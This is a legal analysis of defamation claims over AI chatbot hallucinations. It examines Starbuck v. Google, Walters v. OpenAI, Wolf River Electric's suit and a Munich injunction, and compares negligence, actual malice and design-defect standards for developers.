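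On damages, Google wanted the court to apply the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives and where plaintiffs must prove an injury. Adams did not need to choose between the two states' laws, because emotional distress counts as an injury in Tennessee too, and Starbuck had described his fear, amid death threats, that someone would attack him or his family because of the accusations.

The ruling on actual malice matters more to Brown's argument. The parties agreed, for the purposes of the motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove that the individuals responsible for the outputs acted with actual malice. Google argued that its warnings to users ruled out malice, but Adams could not tell from the complaint what those warnings said or who had seen them.

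Starbuck's boldest theory is that Gemini's own output revealed its purpose. When a user questioned the chatbot, it produced a statement that its falsehoods came from "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. If that were true, people at Google would have intended the harm and Brown's problem would disappear. Google said that manipulative prompts had probably produced the statement. Adams acknowledged that the theory was "sensational", a word Calvert (2026) repeats in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, but would not reject it before either side had gathered evidence. The judge reasoned that the chatbot might be able to examine its own design and might have described it accurately.

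Volokh had already dismissed such statements as "red herrings" in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*. He does not think they are admissions by Google or even evidence of the facts. This seems right, because a chatbot can generate a plausible account of its own design just as it generates a plausible biography. For example, Starbuck alleges in his complaint that Bard generated a false statement that Google had apologised to him.

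His comparison of two prompts is better evidence. Bard generated arguments for executing him but refused a similar request about Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman. The difference could reflect political bias, or a filter that recognised her name or the wording of the request. Google's public explanation is closer to Brown's account. According to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, a spokesperson said most of the allegations related to hallucination.

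Adams also noted that invented sources can support a finding of malice. The inference is strong for a human reporter, because someone who makes up an article knows it doesn't exist. It is much weaker for a chatbot, since language models routinely generate fake sources without any employee's involvement.

The warnings are therefore Starbuck's best way to show that Google knew, and Volokh agrees that they might be enough if Google's executives and lawyers really knew of the false statements and let them continue. But the posts on X were about Bard and the Spencer claims, which are not among the 22 outputs in the suit. Adams still counted the posts, partly because Google later merged Bard into Gemini. The lawyers' letters were more recent, but the second arrived only two days before the earliest of the 22 outputs. The letters could have identified the same accusations only if Google's chatbots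 had already made them. Neither side gave the court the letters.

Adams accepted that the letters might have listed all 22 statements and reached people who could have acted. Google objected that Starbuck had sent them to its legal department and had not identified any engineer who received them. The judge replied that managing an AI system is a team effort and that the lawyers might be among the people responsible. Starbuck also did not have to explain at this stage how Google could have fixed the problem. To win, he will need evidence of what the letters said, who read them, and what those people could have done before the chatbots produced the accusations again.

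## Can a private person win by proving negligence, and who is left without a remedy?

The accountant has an easier task than the senator. He usually has to prove only negligence, so it doesn't matter whether anyone at the developer knew the story of his fraud conviction was false.

It is hard to decide what reasonable care requires of a chatbot developer. In a suit against a newspaper, the court can ask whether the reporter called the accountant, looked up the court record or trusted a source with a grudge. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, note that the law expects people to investigate before they publish, and that language models don't work this way. If courts applied the newspaper test literally, they would find a developer either always negligent, because it never checks a statement, or never negligent, because no other developer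 checks either.

### From the sentence to the design

Brown's solution is to examine how the company built the system. She writes that a chatbot could have a design defect if its developer built the model "in a way that made it likely to generate defamatory statements". Kaminski's Jotwell review lists her examples: training on datasets full of false content, favouring sensational content over accuracy, taking no steps to reduce hallucinations, and failing to test the system. A court can investigate all of these without asking what anyone believed about the accountant.

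To treat products liability as a separate claim, Brown has to establish that a chatbot is a product and that the economic loss rule, which often bars product claims for purely financial harm, does not apply. A court could probably avoid both questions if it used products liability's design test only to decide whether a developer was negligent.

Musser, Wang and Karr (2024) propose a similar test in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, which a New York University clinic filed in *Walters v. OpenAI* in support of neither side. For decisions made before release, the plaintiff would have to identify a reasonable alternative design that was safer, technically feasible and marketable when the developer built the model. For the period after release, they compare the developer to an employer supervising an employee. A developer can filter particular claims about particular people,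 as OpenAI reportedly did for the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a convicted briber. Failing to use such a measure could be negligent.

The clinic thought a plaintiff must show more than that the company knew its model hallucinated. If hallucination can be reduced but never eliminated, treating that knowledge as proof of negligence would make every release of a language model negligent, and *Gertz* forbids liability without fault.

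Ayres and Balkin also think the right comparison is with a defectively designed product. They would require developers to take reasonable care in choosing training material, build filters, test thoroughly and keep updating the system. A warning to users would not excuse careless design. They would apply a standard of reasonableness even where the law normally requires knowledge or recklessness, because they think software has no liberty for the stricter rule to protect. This standard would also help the senator, but a trial court bound by *Sullivan* could hardly adopt it.

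Volokh sees a drawback in applying negligence to chatbots. A reporter writing about a senator knows the senator is a public figure and can rely on the actual malice rule. He argues on The Volokh Conspiracy that a language model can't reliably identify public figures, so precautions meant to protect private people such as accountants may also soften its answers about senators. But he also thinks there is much to be said for negligence liability, and quotes Justice White's view that other businesses have to pay for the damage they cause.

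### Walters v. OpenAI

The first American court to rule on a chatbot developer's negligence after seeing evidence was deciding an unusually weak case. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes the case. Frederick Riehl, a journalist for AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington state. He already had a press release and a copy of the complaint. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately.

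Riehl then gave ChatGPT a link to the document. Its first reply was that it had no internet access and could not open documents. After he tried repeatedly, it generated a summary in which the suit accused Mark Walters, whom it identified as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, of embezzlement. Walters was actually one of the foundation's media spokesmen, and the lawsuit had nothing to do with him. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

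On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment to OpenAI on three grounds, each enough to end the case, as Tedone (2026) points out in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. On the first ground, factual meaning, Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, a ruling that Durkin later distinguished in *Keene*. Riehl himself had not believed the output.

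The second ground was that Walters had not shown fault. Under Georgia law, negligence depends on what a reasonable publisher with the skill and experience normal in the profession would have done. Walters offered no evidence of that standard or of how OpenAI had fallen short of it. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing this kind of error, and Walters did not try to rebut him. He argued that OpenAI had been careless to release a chatbot it knew would make mistakes. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, because anyone operating a language model would be liable for its every error, however careful the developer had been.

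Walters also had to prove actual malice, because Cason found that he was a public figure, at least on gun rights. He said his radio programme reached 1.2 million people in each 15-minute segment. According to AEI, Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that the output Riehl received would probably be false.

The third ground was that Walters could not recover damages. He admitted in his deposition that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for any actual loss. Georgia requires a plaintiff to ask for a correction or retraction before recovering punitive damages, and he had not asked for one. He argued that the law should presume harm from an accusation of crime, but Cason held that Walters's admission rebutted any such presumption.

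The negligence ruling rests partly on law and partly on this plaintiff's thin evidence. On the law, Cason ruled that a developer isn't negligent merely for releasing a model it knows will sometimes be wrong. Other courts will probably agree, since the opposite rule would be hard to reconcile with *Gertz*. The rest of the ruling depends on what Walters failed to prove, so a private plaintiff could accept Cason's view of the law and still win if their expert identified a feasible design that would have prevented the output.

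Cason also did not need to decide the negligence question, because a public figure who cannot prove actual malice loses anyway. Her decision does not bind other courts because it came from a trial court. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the case was so poor that it offered only limited lessons.

Goldman pointed out that if courts measure care by industry practice, OpenAI can more or less set its own standard, because it is one of the largest companies in the industry. Plaintiffs could answer with evidence that the whole industry neglected defamation. Volokh noted on The Volokh Conspiracy that in its 100-page technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described work to prevent several kinds of harmful output but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. He suggested that it might be unreasonable to put so much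 effort into suppressing offensive but lawful text and none into preventing defamation.

### Wolf River Electric

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has nearly everything Walters lacked. Late in 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), a New York Times article republished by The Star, former customers told them that Google searches had turned up a lawsuit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but the attorney general had never sued the company.

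Google's AI-generated text cited four sources for the claim, but PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that none of them mentioned Wolf River. One was a real April 2022 announcement by the attorney general about other solar companies and lenders. Some versions of the text also advised readers to file complaints against Wolf River with the attorney general's office, and several customers apparently did.

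Wolf River sued in March 2025. Its complaint lists $388,000 in terminated contracts, with names and contract numbers. One customer cancelled a $150,000 solar system even after the chief executive assured him the claims were false. A non-profit organisation withdrew about $174,000 of work, citing "several lawsuits in the last year". The company is asking for at least $110 million, far more than these contracts were worth, and it may have trouble proving the larger figure. But it knows who read the statements and whether they believed them.

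Wolf River is also probably a private figure. In *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh considers its case "considerably stronger" than earlier ones for that reason and because of its financial losses.

The four citations also suggest a possible alternative design, which was missing in *Walters*. Google's system could have checked whether a cited page named the company before displaying an accusation against it. The check looks simple, but an expert would have to confirm that it was practical at the scale of Google search and did not block too many accurate summaries. A plaintiff could also challenge Google's supervision after release. Google said it "acted quickly to fix" the problem once it found out, but in November 2025, eight months after the lawsuit began, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced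 the false claim.

No court has yet tested these arguments. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025, but on 9 January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the 30-day deadline for moving it. Wolf River's lawyers had stated losses of $24.7 million in a letter served with the complaint in March, so Google already had enough information then to know it could ask for a federal court.

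### What reasonable care could achieve

The standard of reasonable care is likely to rise over time, because developers keep finding ways to reduce hallucination. Musser and colleagues gave two examples in their brief. In 2022 Anthropic began training a model on many examples of answers that people had marked as helpful. In 2024 OpenAI announced that its o1 model was more accurate because it generated a chain of reasoning before the final answer, which allowed it to catch errors. Once such a method is standard in the industry, a company that doesn't use it may be negligent, much like a newspaper that ignores its profession's usual practice for checking stories.

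By the same reasoning, a plaintiff might compare one developer's model with another's, although Cason had no such comparison before her. If one company can sell a model that usually declines to answer when it lacks information, an expert could present it as a feasible alternative to a model that guesses. The accountant's problem arises when a model has little information about someone and answers anyway.

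A developer could reasonably reply that a model that is cautious about most subjects may still invent a conviction for an obscure person. A design that declines more often may also be less useful, and courts weigh lost usefulness against the risk avoided. Later improvements would not help Walters or Wolf River either, because a court would judge a design by what was feasible when the company built it.

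### Who recovers and who does not

The likely outcomes under the rulings so far are these:

| Plaintiff | What decides the claim | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Public figure, first output | Nobody at the developer knew of the statement | Loses |
| Public figure, same falsehood repeated after a specific complaint | Whether the right employees knew and could have acted | Has a real chance, though no plaintiff has yet won this way |
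| Private person with provable loss | Expert evidence of a better design or of poor supervision | Has the best chance |
| Private person without provable loss | Whether the court will presume harm | Usually recovers little or nothing |
| Anyone who never learns of the output | Nothing, because there is no lawsuit | Recovers nothing |

The *Gertz* limit on presumed damages has an exception that may help a private person who cannot prove a loss, depending on the subject of the falsehood. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building company had filed for bankruptcy. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed presumed damages without actual malice because the report did not concern a public issue. A chatbot's answer about a local accountant, read by two or three people, looks rather similar. The developer would reply that a fraud conviction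 is a public matter, and Cason did treat the embezzlement accusation against Walters as one of public concern.

Cost is a separate obstacle. Musser and his co-authors concede that plaintiffs may need experts to prove a reasonable alternative design. Wolf River, which is claiming millions, can justify that expense, but an accountant who lost one client probably can't, even if his evidence of carelessness is just as good.

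People who never hear of the output are even worse off. The search records that Lidsky and Daves want developers to keep would show who had read a false answer, but someone has to know to ask for them. Many states allow only a year or two to sue for defamation, so a plaintiff who discovers an old output may be too late.

Some plaintiffs with a good claim never get a public ruling on it. Jeffery Battle, the professor whom Microsoft's Bing merged with a convicted terrorist, sued Microsoft in a federal court in Maryland in 2023. In October 2024 the court sent the dispute to arbitration, a private hearing, because Microsoft's terms of service required it. Lambert found nothing on the docket to show that the arbitration had finished. Someone else's agreement with a developer cannot take away the accountant's rights, but terms he accepted himself can limit them, and many accountants have accepted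 Microsoft's terms by opening an account.

Other claims end in settlement. In April 2025, before he sued Google, Starbuck sued Meta over text from its Llama model that he had found in an image on X. The text placed him at the Capitol riot and linked him to the QAnon conspiracy theory. Meta settled in August without formally answering the complaint, and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. It would not say whether it paid him. As a public figure, Starbuck had to meet a harder legal test, so Meta may have settled more because of his large following and the bad publicity than because of the strength of his claim, and the accountant can't put that kind of pressure on a company.

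Brown told The New York Times in November 2025 that few if any of these cases would reach trial. She expected companies that look vulnerable to settle, because a verdict against a developer could bring many more claims from people who find falsehoods about themselves. If she is right, the strongest cases will end in private payments and set no precedent for others. Google has so far contested the suits by Starbuck, Keene and Wolf River, but none of them has come close to trial.

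No American court is known to have awarded damages for a chatbot's falsehood, and The New York Times reported that no such case appeared to have reached a jury. In June 2026, Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* still described a clear gap between the harm people suffer and the remedies open to them. The rulings in plaintiffs' favour since then, in *Starbuck* and *Keene*, only allowed claims to continue.

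### The Munich injunction

The two German publishers who sued Google in Munich got a remedy without proving negligence. When users searched for Verlagshaus24 or its subsidiary GeraMond with the word "scam", which autocomplete suggested, Google's AI Overview said the company was known for dubious business practices. *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results* reports that it had confused the publishers with other firms. Google did not correct the text after the publishers sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to Security Management. The court then ordered Google to remove the statements or pay a fine. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) notes that by October 2026 a second German court had also treated AI answers as the platform's own speech.

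Under German law, someone whose rights are being violated can get an injunction of this kind without proving fault, but the German Civil Code generally requires intention or negligence for damages. The Munich court could therefore rule against Google without deciding how much care a developer owes, though the publishers would still face a version of that question if they wanted compensation.

American judges are much more reluctant than German judges to forbid speech. Those who grant injunctions against defamation usually do so only after a final ruling that the statement is false and defamatory, so the plaintiff still has to prove fault. A German-style order would suit an accountant who has no measurable loss and mainly wants the chatbot to stop producing the story.
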